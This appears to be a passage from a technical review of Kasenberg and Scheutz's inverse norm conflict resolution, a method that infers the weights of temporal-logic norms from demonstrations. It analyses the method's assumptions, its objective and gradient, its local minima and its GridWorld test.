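The planner uses the true transition probabilities, so modelling the demonstrator as this planner means assuming that the demonstrator knows them. Suppose the robot in the broken-glass scenario wrongly believed that the human had less than a one-in-40,000 chance of changing rooms at each step. Leaving the glass would then carry a penalty of 100 for the dirt and less than 100 for the risk, so the robot would leave it. An observer who assumed that the robot knew the true figure of one in eight would conclude that it gives injuring a human a weight below about 31, when the real weight is still 40,000.

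*A Simple Doxastic Deontic Logic for Norm-Guided Decision Making* (2026) distinguishes the decision that in fact violates norms least from the one that violates them least given what the agent believes. In one of its examples, the agent doesn't know whether some condition holds. Moving right risks a violation of cost 2 if the condition holds, and not moving right always has a cost of 1. The agent guards against the worst case and doesn't move. An observer who knew that the condition did not hold might think the agent had broken a norm needlessly. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that agents rarely know the transition probabilities fully, and they leave unknown and partly observable worlds to future work.

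The model also assumes that the demonstrator acts optimally over an unlimited future. At γ = 0.99, an event 100 steps away still counts for 37% of its full weight, so it can affect a choice made now. The robot that docks early to avoid a dead battery plans this way. Someone who vacuums until the battery dies may simply not have thought about charging, but the method would infer that they put a low weight on clean rooms.

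The planner judges how bad a violation is only by how long it lasts. Kasenberg and Scheutz call this the critical assumption behind their violation cost and concede that it is probably false of real moral norms, though they believe their approach could accommodate other measures. Counting time steps gives a scratch and a lost finger the same cost if each makes "injured" true for one step. It also gives the same cost to a robot that walks out with one stolen item and one that walks out with two. Kasenberg and colleagues count each stolen object separately, which distinguishes the two thefts but not the two injuries.

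The count also depends on what a proposition means. In the scenarios, damage adds a penalty of 200 once, when it happens, although the robot can never recover its health. If "robotDamaged" meant "has damage" and stayed true from then on, the same event would add a penalty of 20,000. An observer who misread the proposition would have to change the weight by a factor of 100 to explain the same behaviour.

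The robot discounts future violations by a factor of γ = 0.99 per step, so a violation 69 steps from now counts half as much as one now. This decides what it does in the phone scenario. Each step of delay in vacuuming the glass reduces the cost of the damage by 1%, which is 2, and adds only 1 for the dirt, so once the human is safe the robot puts the job off forever. At γ = 0.996 the permanent dirt would cost 250, and the robot would vacuum the glass. An observer who sees the robot leave the glass and assumes γ = 0.99 can conclude that a step of damage weighs more than about 104 steps of dirt. One who assumes γ = 0.999 will conclude that it weighs more than about 1,004. The robot's behaviour is the same in both cases, and the observer can't ask most demonstrators for their discount factor.

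Kasenberg and Scheutz call it debatable whether the wrongness of a future violation should be discounted at all, but they use discounting to keep the costs finite. They consider two alternatives. They think planning over a fixed number of steps would be similarly short-sighted. If the robot instead minimised the average cost per step over an infinite future, temporary violations would not matter at all. It could let the human step on the glass once and clean it up afterwards, and its average cost would be the same as if the human had never stepped on it.

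*Generating Explanations for Temporal Logic Planner Decisions* (Kasenberg, Thielstrom and Scheutz, 2020) removed the discount by no longer counting how long a norm is violated. In this later planner a norm is either broken or not, so the total is finite without discounting. This has the same drawback as the fixed rewards of 2013, because a robot that has broken "always keep the rooms clean" once has no further reason to clean.

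The violation cost covers only norms, with no term for effort, convenience or gain. Kasenberg and Scheutz note that a designer can add a goal or a reward to the planner, but the norms take precedence, so the addition only decides between options with the same violation cost. If a person leaves the glass on the floor because they are tired, the model can only represent them as someone who cares little about injury or a great deal about avoiding damage.

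The experiment with reward-driven agents described in the first section gives little reason to relax this assumption. In that experiment, Kasenberg and colleagues searched for formulas that fitted the behaviour, and the formulas could refer to individual grid cells. A method that only adjusts the weights on a fixed list of norms is much less able to account for a motive missing from the list.

The planner is also slow. With N norms, every physical action has 2ᴺ versions, one for each combination of norms kept and suspended. That is 16 versions with four norms and 1,024 with ten, and the number of product states grows as well. Kasenberg and Scheutz suggest using heuristics to select the norms likely to matter in a given situation, but they did not build any. The 2020 planner still takes exponential time in the number of norms, and Kasenberg and colleagues describe it on the poster for the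 2020 paper as "impractical for nontrivial domains".

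## Inverse norm conflict resolution: building and optimising the objective

Kasenberg and Scheutz call their method for inferring weights inverse norm conflict resolution. The algorithm builds one policy from recordings of the demonstrator and another from a candidate set of weights, then adjusts the weights to make the second policy as close to the first as possible.

### The observed policy

The planner chooses actions based on the product state, but a recording contains only world states and actions. The observer therefore has to "lift" each recording by pairing every world state with automaton states. This takes some guesswork, because an automaton's state depends on which steps the demonstrator suspended, and suspensions can't be observed.

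Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*, had already solved this problem for a single norm. Their procedure keeps a table of the lowest violation cost of reaching each automaton state, the same kind of table the planning robot uses when it goes back over past suspensions. After the last step, it adds to each entry the expected violation cost if the demonstrator acted at random from then on. It then picks the lowest total and traces back the automaton states that led there. Kasenberg and Scheutz admit that the assumption of random behaviour is probably wrong, but they prefer it to assuming continued obedience, which would make the violation cost artificially low.

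With several norms, the observer can lift a recording for each norm separately, because the penalties add up and random behaviour doesn't depend on any of the norms. The result is the same for any positive weights, so the algorithm has to do this only once.

Lifting uses hindsight that the demonstrator didn't have. When the care robot in the previous section went on helping for two steps after the patient withdrew consent, deleting the withdrawal carried the smallest penalty. Unless the assumed random behaviour afterwards changes this result, the lifted recording leaves out the withdrawal and places the robot in the "consent" state, where the norm requires it to help. The observer would then see two steps of obedience, as it would if a human carer had ignored the patient.

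Next, the algorithm collects the actions that the demonstrator took at least once in each product state and treats all of them as permissible. Kasenberg and Scheutz justify this by their assumption that the demonstrator acts optimally. In a product state that the demonstrator never visited, every available action counts as permissible. The observed policy πᵒ chooses uniformly among the permissible actions:

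πᵒ(s, a) = 1/|A*(s)| if a is in A*(s), and 0 otherwise,

where A*(s) is the set of permissible actions in product state s and |A*(s)| is its size.

### Comparing the observed policy with a set of weights

For candidate weights w, the planner works out a list of expected violation costs for each action, Viol(s, a) = (Viol₁, …, Viol_N). These are the costs, norm by norm, of taking action a and then following the best plan for w. The Boltzmann policy turns them into probabilities:

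π_w(s, a) = exp(−β w·Viol(s, a)) / Σ exp(−β w·Viol(s, a′)),

where w·Viol is the weighted sum of the violation costs. Kasenberg and Scheutz prefer this policy to the optimal one partly because it changes smoothly with the violation costs. It describes a slightly odd demonstrator, who may slip now but evaluates each action as if they would never slip again.

Relative entropy, also called Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one probability distribution is from another. The algorithm computes it in each product state:

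C_w(s) = Σ πᵒ(s, a) · log(πᵒ(s, a) / π_w(s, a)).

In the earlier example, two actions with weighted costs 1 and 2 have probabilities of 0.73 and 0.27 at β = 1. If the demonstrator only ever took the lower-cost action, the relative entropy is log(1/0.73) = 0.31. If they only took the higher-cost one, it is 1.31. If they took both, it is 0.12.

The objective adds these numbers up along the behaviour that πᵒ would produce in the model, with later steps discounted:

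Obj(w) = E[C_w(s₀) + γC_w(s₁) + γ²C_w(s₂) + …].

A Bellman equation like the planner's, with C_w in place of the penalties and πᵒ in place of the best action, gives this sum for every product state. Each state therefore counts according to how soon and how often πᵒ would reach it in the model, regardless of what the recordings contain. If a situation with a one-in-a-thousand chance of arising in the model appeared in one recording out of ten, the demonstrator's choice there would count for about a hundredth of what its share of the recordings suggests. The discount also seems hard to justify here, because late choices are as good evidence as early ones.

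In states that the demonstrator never visited, πᵒ is uniform over all actions only because nobody knows what the demonstrator would do. Including these states in the relative entropy would treat this as evidence that all the actions are equally bad. Kasenberg and Scheutz avoid this by setting the cost and its gradient to zero there. Read literally, their description applies this to the states that occur in the recordings, but that would make the objective zero for all weights, so they must mean the unvisited states. The published pseudocode omits this exception, so anyone who implements the algorithm has to add it.

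### Adjusting the weights

To lower the objective, the algorithm needs to know how it changes with each weight. The logarithm of the Boltzmann policy is

log π_w(s, a) = −β w·Viol(s, a) − log Σ exp(−β w·Viol(s, a′)).

If the violation costs stay fixed, the first term has the derivative −β·Viol(s, a), and the second has β times the average of Viol under π_w. Averaging over πᵒ and changing the sign gives the gradient of the relative entropy:

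∇C_w(s) ≈ β · [Σ πᵒ(s, a)·Viol(s, a) − Σ π_w(s, a)·Viol(s, a)].

For each norm, the gradient is β times the difference between the observed violation and the violation expected under the weights. If the demonstrator breaks a norm more than expected, the gradient for that norm is positive and the algorithm lowers the norm's weight.

Suppose a driver can either cross the line or wait. Each option violates a different norm once, and both norms have a weight of 0.5, so the expected number of violations under the model is 0.5 for each norm. The driver crosses, which violates the line norm once and doesn't violate the norm against waiting. At β = 5, the gradient is therefore (2.5, −2.5). With a step size of 0.01, the new weights are 0.475 for the line norm and 0.525 for the norm against waiting.

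A step can also make a weight negative or change the sum of the weights, so after each step the algorithm projects the weights back to non-negative numbers that sum to one. The usual projection picks the nearest such set of weights. For example, it turns (0.7, 0.5, −0.1) into (0.6, 0.4, 0).

If every crossing in the recordings looks like this one, the process keeps lowering the line's weight until it reaches zero. Any weight below 0.5 would make crossing the best choice, but a lower weight always makes it a little more probable. The evidence only shows that the driver cares less about the line than about avoiding a wait, but a weight of zero implies that they don't care about the line at all.

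A prior, which states in advance how plausible each set of weights is, would counteract this. In *MAP Inference for Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Choi and Kim tested priors on reward weights in a simulated grid of 576 cells with 36 weights. With a uniform prior, the recovered weights were on average 4.45 away from the true ones. The distance fell to 0.83 when the prior was the Gaussian distribution from which Choi and Kim had drawn the true weights, which a real observer wouldn't know. Both sets of recovered weights led to about equally good policies, so a method can reproduce behaviour well and still get the weights badly wrong.

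The planner's value iteration takes the most computation. At γ = 0.99, each sweep through the product states is only guaranteed to shrink the remaining error by 1%, so reducing it to a hundredth can take about 460 sweeps. Kasenberg and Scheutz therefore run only one sweep for the violation costs and one for the gradient between weight updates, and stop when the weights, the costs and the gradient have all settled. The violation costs lag behind the weights while the algorithm runs, but should match them at the end. Even with this change, the algorithm's running time is exponential in the number of norms, like the planner's, and they call it impractical for real systems.

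Plain gradient descent also depends on the units of the violation costs. Neu and Szepesvári (2012), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, fitted reward weights to behaviour in a simulated grid and then replaced the reward features with random mixtures of them. The average error of plain gradient descent rose from 0.0011 to 0.0256. Natural gradients, which correct each step for how the weights are expressed, had an error of 0.0051 before the change and 0 after. The costs of violating different norms can differ a lot in scale, since a violation of one norm may last a single step and a violation of another may last forever.

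### What the uniform policy leaves out

The relative entropy is closely related to the likelihood, which is the probability that the model gives to the recorded choices. Let n(s, a) be the number of times the demonstrator took action a in product state s, and n(s) the number of visits to s. If πᵒ were the observed frequency n(s, a)/n(s), and each state counted n(s) times, the objective would be

Σ n(s)·C_w(s) = −Σ n(s, a)·log π_w(s, a) + constant.

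The sum on the right is the log-likelihood of the recorded choices, taken one at a time. The constant, Σ n(s, a)·log(n(s, a)/n(s)), doesn't contain the weights, so minimising this objective would be the same as maximising the likelihood. Ratia, Montesano and Martinez-Cantin (2012), in *On the Performance of Maximum Likelihood Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, write the likelihood of reward weights in this form. Maximum likelihood gave the best results of the methods they compared on grid worlds and a sailing problem.

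Kasenberg and Scheutz's objective differs because its uniform policy ignores how often the demonstrator takes each action. Suppose a driver faces the same choice ten times, crosses nine times and waits once. The observed policy gives each action a probability of one half, and the Boltzmann policy can match this only if both actions have the same cost. The algorithm therefore returns weights of 0.5 and 0.5.

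Fitting to the observed frequencies at β = 5 would give the line a weight of 0.28 and waiting a weight of 0.72. The recorded choices are about 40 times more probable under these weights than under equal ones. The uniform policy would still give each a weight of 0.5 if the driver had crossed 999 times and waited once.

Discarding frequencies does no harm for the demonstrator Kasenberg and Scheutz assume. Their planner picks at random among equally good actions and never takes a worse one, so anything it does is optimal and the frequencies are just noise. But if a demonstrator makes occasional mistakes, the algorithm treats those mistakes as optimal, and more data makes the problem worse. For example, in a state where one action costs 1 more than the other, a demonstrator who follows the Boltzmann policy with β = 5 takes the higher-cost action 0.7% of the time. After 100 visits there is about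 an even chance that they have taken it at least once, and from then on the algorithm treats the two actions as equally good. With enough data this happens in every state they keep returning to.

Replacing the uniform policy with the observed frequencies would be a small change to the algorithm, and πᵒ would still need computing only once.

### The part of the gradient that the algorithm ignores

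Kasenberg and Scheutz call their gradient approximate because the formula ignores how changing the weights can change the best plan, and therefore the violation costs. They report only that the formula works well in practice, but the effect it ignores is zero for almost all weights.

The weighted cost of an action is the lowest that any plan π can achieve after it:

Q_w(s, a) = min over π of w·Viol^π(s, a).

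Its full derivative is Viol(s, a) plus a second term, Σ wᵢ·∇Violᵢ(s, a), which the algorithm drops. With finitely many product states and actions, there are only finitely many plans to compare. If one of them is strictly best, it remains best after a small enough change in the weights. The violation costs then stay the same, so the second term is zero. This is an instance of the envelope theorem, which lets one differentiate an optimised quantity as if the optimal choice were fixed. Neu and Szepesvári prove the corresponding result for reward functions, except on a set of parameters of measure zero, which a random draw would almost never hit. Ratia and colleagues also present a formula that ignores the change of policy as an approximation, although it solves Neu and Szepesvári's equation exactly.

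On the street with the parked van from the section on route planning, passing wide puts the car in the oncoming lane for 12 seconds, and passing tight keeps it too close to the van for 3 seconds. If the lane rule has weight w and the clearance rule 1 − w, the street costs the lower of 12w and 3(1 − w). The driver could instead take another street, with 2 seconds in the oncoming lane and 1 second too close to a parked car, at a cost of 2w + (1 − w) = 1 + w. The table leaves out the discount and uses β = 1.

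| Weight on lane rule (w) | Cost of van street | Cost of other street | Probability of taking van street |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.73 |
| 0.1 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.48 |
| 0.2 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 0.88 |

The wide route past the van is best at w = 0.1 and remains best at w = 0.11, so the algorithm's gradient is exact. The derivative is undefined only at w = 0.2, where the two routes are equally good.

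An optimiser can't rely on avoiding such points, because the best fit may be one of them. If the driver takes the other street, the best-fitting weight is exactly 0.2, because that value makes the van street as unattractive as possible. Gradient steps raise the weight when it is below 0.2 and lower it when it is above, so an algorithm with a fixed step size keeps jumping back and forth around 0.2.

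The projection also produces ties, because it can set a weight to exactly zero. Suppose the norm against interrupting a speaker has weight zero, and the robot can deliver a message now, while the speaker is on a call, or a minute later, when the call is over. The two plans tie, so the planner picks each half the time and the algorithm records half an interruption. Any positive weight on the norm would make the planner always wait, so the correct derivative for an increase from zero would use zero interruptions.

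Running only one sweep between updates is a more ordinary source of error, because the gradient then uses costs computed with earlier weights. Neu and Szepesvári suggest interleaving planning and parameter updates in much the same way, since a small change in the parameters should change the solution only slightly. Choi and Kim instead compute the region of reward functions for which the current policy is optimal, and plan again only when a step leaves that region. The same method should work for norm weights, because the violation costs are constant inside each region.

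One can also remove the ties. *Bellman Gradient Iteration for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Sui and Burdick, 2017) replaces the Bellman equation with approximations that make the value of an action differentiable with respect to the reward. Applied to norms, this method would no longer assume that the demonstrator follows exactly the best plan.

### Local minima

Even with an exact gradient, descent can end at weights that are worse than others elsewhere. Apart from a constant, the relative entropy in one state is

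β·Σ πᵒ(s, a)·Q_w(s, a) + log Σ exp(−β·Q_w(s, a)).

Each Q_w is a minimum of functions that are linear in the weights, so it is concave (its graph bends downwards). The first part of the sum is therefore concave too. The second part is convex, because −β·Q_w is convex and taking the logarithm of a sum of exponentials preserves convexity. The sum of a concave and a convex function can have several local minima. Choi and Kim prove the corresponding result for rewards, where the optimal value is convex, and note that a gradient method may then find only a local optimum.

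Suppose a camera at the junction records only the driver turning into the van street. This turn is likely if the driver doesn't care about the lane and plans to pass wide (w = 0), and also if they don't care about clearance and plan to pass tight (w = 1). The second explanation fits better, giving the turn a probability of 0.88 against 0.73 for the first. But descent that starts at w = 0.1 ends at 0, while descent that starts at 0.5 ends at 1. An unlucky start would leave the observer believing that the driver doesn't care about the lane, when the better explanation is that the driver cares only about the lane.

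A longer recording would resolve this, since it would show how the driver passed the van. The problem arises because the demonstrator still has choices to make when the recording stops. If no choices remained after the first action, each action's violation costs would be fixed, Q_w would be linear, and the objective would be convex, with no false minima.

The published pseudocode doesn't give starting weights or include several runs from different starts, which would be the simplest safeguard. With four norms, an observer could even try all 1,771 sets of weights in steps of 0.05, though each would need its own run of the planner.

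In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Convex Optimization*, Zhu, Zhang and Boedecker (2025) object that most inverse reinforcement learning relies on nonconvex optimisation, which makes it hard to get robust and reproducible results. They return to a convex formulation from 2000 by Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who showed that the rewards under which a given policy is optimal satisfy a set of linear inequalities. Norm weights would also satisfy linear inequalities, because the penalty for suspending norms is linear in the weights. An observer could then look for weights that satisfy all the inequalities at once, without getting stuck in a local minimum.

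The inequalities require knowing the demonstrator's policy in every product state, though, and a single mistake could leave no sensible weights that satisfy them all. Putting all the weight on a norm that is never at stake, such as "never collide" on an empty road, would satisfy them because every action would be optimal. Kasenberg and Scheutz's objective doesn't favour such weights, because they make the Boltzmann policy uniform, which fits any consistent pattern of choices badly.

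### Searching for the norms themselves

Inverse norm conflict resolution needs a list of norms to start from. The 2017 method, which supplied the lifting procedure, searches for the norm itself. It looks for one LTL formula that explains all the recorded behaviour. The observed behaviour alone can't identify such a formula, because a trivial one such as "always true" fits everything, so Kasenberg and Scheutz compare the demonstrator with an agent that acts at random:

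Obj(φ) = Viol_φ(πᵒ) − Viol_φ(random policy).

A lower score means that the demonstrator obeys the formula φ better compared with random behaviour. A second objective counts the symbols in the formula, which favours simpler formulas when the scores are similar.

This score wouldn't work for inferring weights. Neither the observed policy nor the random one depends on them, so the weighted score would be Σ wᵢ·(Violᵢ(πᵒ) − Violᵢ(random)). Minimising it would always put all the weight on the norm that the demonstrator obeys best compared with chance, so it could never represent a trade-off between norms. The 2018 objective can, because it compares the demonstrator with a policy that changes with the weights.

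Kasenberg and Scheutz searched for formulas using genetic programming, which keeps a population of candidate formulas and repeatedly recombines and mutates the best ones. They ran it 20 times in each of two simulated worlds, with a population of 100 formulas over 50 generations, and considered only formulas that begin with "always".

In the simpler world, an agent could try to reach a good state, but each attempt had a 1% chance of success. The demonstrator tried at every step and got there once in three recordings of ten steps. Kasenberg and Scheutz first scored only the states that the demonstrator reached. In 18 of the 20 runs, the only formula that survived was "always false", which no behaviour can satisfy. When they scored the policy as above, which takes the demonstrator's actions into account, the correct formula "always good" survived in all 20. Scoring only outcomes can therefore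 make an unlucky demonstrator seem indifferent, a problem the 2018 objective avoids by using actions.

The other world had a vacuum robot whose actual rule was, roughly, to keep vacuuming until the room is clean. In all 20 runs, the search returned "the room is always clean" and "the room is clean again and again" instead of this rule. Kasenberg and Scheutz say the first of these arguably describes the robot better, because it is simpler and leads to the same behaviour. So a correct fit to behaviour doesn't reveal which rule the demonstrator had in mind. They acknowledge that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would probably have handled both worlds faster. The search with the action-based score took about nine hours on average in the vacuum world, which had 77 states.

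Later research on learning formulas mostly does not model the demonstrator as a planner. Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026), in *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, look for the shortest formula that separates good from bad examples when sensor faults may have corrupted the recordings. In one test, the true rule was that the air conditioning must be on one step after a room is both hot and occupied. In three of four cases their method returned "whenever the air conditioning is on, the room is occupied", which reverses the rule and leaves out the temperature. The method also requires labelled examples of bad behaviour, which an observer of one person rarely has. *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* (2022), which cites the 2017 paper, addresses learning from good examples alone.

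Kasenberg planned to combine the two methods so that an observer could learn norms and their weights together. No later paper appears to have done this, or to have run the 2018 algorithm on recordings of people. Kasenberg and Scheutz also proposed that the observer could present the demonstrator with new moral dilemmas, chosen to be as informative as possible. *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) applies a similar idea to learning formulas. Choosing dilemmas this way would help with several of the problems above in learning weights. For example, an observer who could set the length of the driver's wait could find the delay at which the driver starts to cross, instead of settling for a weight of zero.

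## The GridWorld test of inverse norm conflict resolution

Kasenberg and Scheutz tested inverse norm conflict resolution once, on a simulated agent in a grid of nine cells. They generated the demonstrations with their own planner, so the demonstrator met every assumption of the method. The test therefore shows only whether the algorithm can invert the planner.

### The grid and the results

The agent starts in the bottom-left cell. The top-left cell is the "good cell" and the cell between them is the "bad cell". The agent can move north, south, east or west. A move succeeds 80% of the time and otherwise takes the agent in one of the other three directions. A move off the grid leaves the agent where it is. The agent has two norms, "always be in the good cell" (G goodCell, weight w₁) and "never be in the bad cell" (G ¬badCell, weight w₂). They conflict because the shortest way to the good cell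 leads through the bad one.

The best behaviour depends only on the ratio w₂/w₁. Kasenberg and Scheutz found four regimes and picked one pair of weights from each. The planner produced ten episodes of ten steps for each pair. The algorithm then had to infer the weights of four norms, the demonstrator's own two and two "distractors" it didn't have, "never be in the good cell" (w₃) and "always be in the bad cell" (w₄). They used β = 150 and a step size of 10⁻⁵, and stopped when all values changed by less than 10⁻⁶ or after 10,000 iterations.

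| w₂/w₁ | Demonstrator's behaviour | True (w₁, w₂) | Recovered (w₁, w₂, w₃, w₄) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1.82 | Goes straight through the bad cell | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.668, 0.332, 0, 0) |
| 1.82 to 9.5 | Goes round through the centre cell | (0.25, 0.75) | (0.324, 0.673, 0.002, 0) |
| 9.5 to 14 | Goes round along the right-hand edge | (0.08, 0.92) | (0.082, 0.898, 0, 0.019) |
| Above 14 | Ignores the good cell and avoids the bad one | (0.06, 0.94) | (0, 0.934, 0.066, 0) |

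For the three demonstrators that head for the good cell, the distractors have weights close to zero and the recovered ratio falls in the right regime. The recovered weights also reproduce the demonstrator's policy in every cell, including the bottom-right cell, which the demonstrator that went straight through never visited. For the demonstrator that stays away, the recovered policy is wrong in some cells. Kasenberg and Scheutz report one result for each pair of weights, so the test doesn't show how much the results would vary with different recordings.

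### Where the thresholds come from

The threshold between going straight and going round is easy to derive if moves never fail. The agent incurs w₁ for every step that ends outside the good cell and w₂ for every step that ends in the bad cell. The direct route takes two moves. The first ends in the bad cell, at a cost of w₁ + w₂, and the second reaches the good cell, where the agent can stay at no cost. The route through the centre takes four moves, and the first three end outside the good cell, at a cost of w₁ + γw₁ + γ²w₁. The direct route is better when

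w₁ + w₂ < w₁(1 + γ + γ²), which means w₂ < w₁(γ + γ²).

The threshold is 1.97 at γ = 0.99 and approaches 2 as γ approaches 1, because going through the bad cell saves two steps outside the good cell. This route is worthwhile if one step in the bad cell counts for less than those two steps.

The published threshold of 1.82 is a little lower, partly because a failed move can keep the agent in the bad cell for another step or send it back to the start. Solving the planner's equations with a 1/15 probability of moving in each wrong direction and almost no discounting gives 1.86. Kasenberg and Scheutz don't give the discount factor for this test, but a value just below one would explain the rest of the difference.

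If moves never failed, those would be the only two regimes. The route along the right-hand edge takes six moves and the route through the centre takes four. Neither enters the bad cell, so the edge route just adds two steps outside the good cell and is never best while w₁ is positive. Never entering the good cell is even worse, with a discounted penalty of 100w₁ at γ = 0.99, compared with about 3w₁ for the route through the centre.

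Failed moves change this by making it risky to be next to the bad cell. An agent that moves north from the centre cell has a 1/15 chance of slipping west into the bad cell. The good cell is also next to the bad cell, so an agent that presses against the outer wall to stay in the good cell still has a 1/15 chance of slipping south into the bad one at every step. In the long run, an agent that keeps returning to the good cell spends about 82% of its steps there and about 6% in the bad cell. An agent that stays on the right-hand side spends about 0.1% of its steps in the bad cell and almost none in the good one. Staying away therefore adds about 0.82w₁ to the weighted violation per step and removes about 0.0585w₂. The two are equal when w₂ is 14 times w₁, which agrees with the published threshold.

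The same arithmetic explains the edge route. At w₂ = 9.5w₁, an agent that has reached the good cell still incurs about 0.75w₁ per step, mostly from slips into the bad cell. Each extra step on the way there therefore adds only the difference between w₁ and 0.75w₁, about 0.25w₁. The edge route needs two more successful moves, or about 2.5 more steps, which adds roughly 0.63w₁. Going through the centre carries a 1/15 chance of a violation with weight 9.5w₁, which also adds about 0.63w₁ in expectation.

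### Why only a range of weights comes back

Demonstrators with ratios of 3 and 9 would behave identically in this grid, so nobody could use a recording to tell them apart. If w₁ and w₂ sum to one, the demonstrator goes straight when w₁ is above 0.355, goes through the centre when it is between 0.095 and 0.355, goes along the edge when it is between 0.067 and 0.095, and stays away when it is below 0.067. Kasenberg and Scheutz expected the algorithm to find which of these ranges w₁ falls in, but not the exact weights.

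The widths of these ranges affect how impressive the results look. For the edge route, the algorithm recovered w₁ = 0.082 when the true value was 0.08, but with no weight on the distractors, any answer in the right range would have been within about 0.015 of the truth. For the direct route, w₁ could be anything from 0.355 to 1, and the algorithm's answer was off by 0.168.

A different grid would have different thresholds. Suppose moves never fail, γ is close to one, and a wall closes off the centre cell. The shortest way round is then the edge route, so going straight saves four steps and is best when w₂ is below 4w₁. A demonstrator with a ratio w₂/w₁ of 3 would go round in the open grid and straight through in the walled one. From the two recordings, an observer could infer that the ratio is between 2 and 4.

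In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) study how to choose such environments when inferring ordinary rewards. Their algorithm cycles through the available environments to get a rough estimate, then asks for demonstrations in whichever one would add the most information. In their experiments it needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the methods they compared it with.

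They also cite proofs that demonstrations in only two sufficiently different environments can determine a reward. Those proofs assume the demonstrator follows a kind of Boltzmann policy and the observer knows its β. Under these assumptions, how often the demonstrator takes a slightly worse route shows how much worse they consider it. Kasenberg and Scheutz's demonstrator never takes a worse route, so each new grid gives only an upper or lower bound on the ratio, and it would take many grids to narrow the ratio down.

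### What put the recovered value inside the range

The previous section showed that a driver who always crosses the line is best explained by a weight of zero on the line. Similarly, w₂ should be zero here. Suppose there are only two routes, straight through or round by the centre, moves never fail, γ is close to one and the only norms are the two real ones. Because w₁ + w₂ = 1, the violation cost is 1 for going straight and 3w₁, or 3 − 3w₂, for going round. The difference in favour of going straight is 2 − 3w₂, which is largest when w₂ is zero. At β = 1, the Boltzmann policy goes straight with probability 0.88 at w₂ = 0 but only 0.73 at w₂ = 0.332, the value the algorithm returned.

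The reason is that Kasenberg and Scheutz set β to 150. At w₂ = 0.332, going round has a cost about 1 higher than going straight, so the model gives it a probability of about e⁻¹⁵⁰. The fit is already as good as it can be within numerical precision, so the gradient that would push the weight lower is almost zero.

With the published step size, each update in the two-route version lowers w₂ by 0.00225 times the probability the model assigns to going round. The updates fall below the stopping threshold of 10⁻⁶ when w₂ is about 0.65, just inside the limit of 0.667. A run that starts at w₂ = 0.8 would therefore stop near 0.65, and one that starts at 0.4 would stay there. Both final weights fit the demonstrations almost perfectly, and Kasenberg and Scheutz don't report their starting weights.

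In the full grid, accidental slips into the centre cell provide some evidence that w₂ is above zero. The agent that normally goes straight should slip into this cell about twice in 100 steps. From there, it can reach the good cell in two moves, either by going north and then west, or by going west through the bad cell and then north. If w₂ were 0, the two routes would be equally good and the agent would sometimes go west, but it always goes north.

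But at β = 150, a w₂ of 0.05 is enough to make the model choose north more than 99% of the time. Values of w₂ from about 0.05 to just below the threshold at 0.645 therefore all fit the behaviour almost equally well, so the learned value of 0.332 must depend largely on where the run started. A high β keeps the algorithm from pushing the weight to zero, but it doesn't make the weight's exact value within that range informative.

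### The distractors are the real norms in reverse

The two distractor norms look like a test of whether the algorithm can ignore irrelevant norms. However, each one is the exact opposite of a real norm, which makes the test much easier to pass. At every time step, the agent is either in the good cell, which violates "never be in the good cell", or outside it, which violates "always be in the good cell". The two violation costs therefore always add up to the same number:

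Viol₁ + Viol₃ = 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ).

Replacing Viol₃ with 1/(1 − γ) − Viol₁ in the weighted sum gives

w₁Viol₁ + w₃Viol₃ = (w₁ − w₃)Viol₁ + w₃/(1 − γ).

The last term is the same for every behaviour, so only the difference w₁ − w₃ affects what the agent does. By the same argument, only w₂ − w₄ matters for the bad cell. For example, weights of (0.625, 0.25, 0.125, 0) and (2/3, 1/3, 0, 0) lead to the same best behaviour, because in both cases the net weight on the bad cell is half that on the good cell.

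Adding the distractors therefore amounts to letting each real norm have a negative weight. Near-zero weights on the distractors show that the algorithm found the right sign for each norm, but not that it could discard a norm that is neither a real norm nor the opposite of one, such as "never be in the top-right cell". An agent on the edge route breaks that norm on its way to the good cell, so the algorithm would have to infer that the violation was incidental.

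The net ratios are 0.50 for the direct route, 2.09 for the centre route and 10.7 for the edge route, against true ratios of 1, 3 and 11.5. All three are below the true ratios, but each is in the right range for its route.

For the demonstrator that stays away, the recovered net weight on the good cell is 0 − 0.066 = −0.066, but the true weight is 0.06, so the algorithm gets the sign wrong. The demonstrator wants to be in the good cell but considers it too close to the bad one, whereas the recovered weights describe an agent that wants to avoid both. From the bad cell, for example, the demonstrator's best move is north into the good cell, which spares it one step's penalty of w₁. With the recovered weights, the best move is east.

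The error would matter more if the bad cell were in the opposite corner. The demonstrator would then go to the good cell and stay there, but a robot with the recovered weights would avoid it.

Kasenberg and Scheutz count this case as the correct regime, because their definition of the regime includes w₁ = 0. They suggest that β caused the error and report that increasing it, with a smaller step size, generally gives better results but takes longer. A higher β would help the model distinguish plans with similar costs, and the costs here are close. At the true weights, staying away costs about 0.061 per step over a long period, and returning to the good cell costs about 0.067.

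But a higher β can't make up for evidence missing from the recordings. The demonstrator starts two cells from the good cell and moves away from it, so the observer mostly sees an agent keeping its distance from both cells.

### A demonstrator with a motive that isn't on the list

In the GridWorld test, the list of norms contained everything the demonstrator cared about, but a real observer can't be sure its list is complete. Suppose the demonstrator also dislikes walking, with a penalty of 0.5w₁ per move, and considers a step in the bad cell 2.5 times as bad as a step outside the good cell. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose moves never fail and there is no discounting.

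| Route | Outside the good cell | In the bad cell | Walking | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | 1w₁ | 2.5w₁ | 1w₁ | 4.5w₁ |
| Round by the centre | 3w₁ | 0 | 2w₁ | 5w₁ |

The demonstrator goes straight every time. An observer who knows only the two norms will conclude that w₂ is below 2w₁, because otherwise going round would have been better. In fact w₂ is 2.5w₁, and more recordings won't correct the error because they will all show the same path.

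The high β makes the observer very confident in the wrong answer. With the true ratio and weights that sum to one, the two norms alone make the penalty for going straight 0.143 higher than for going round. At β = 150, going straight would then have a probability of about one in two billion, so a single trip is enough to rule out the true ratio.

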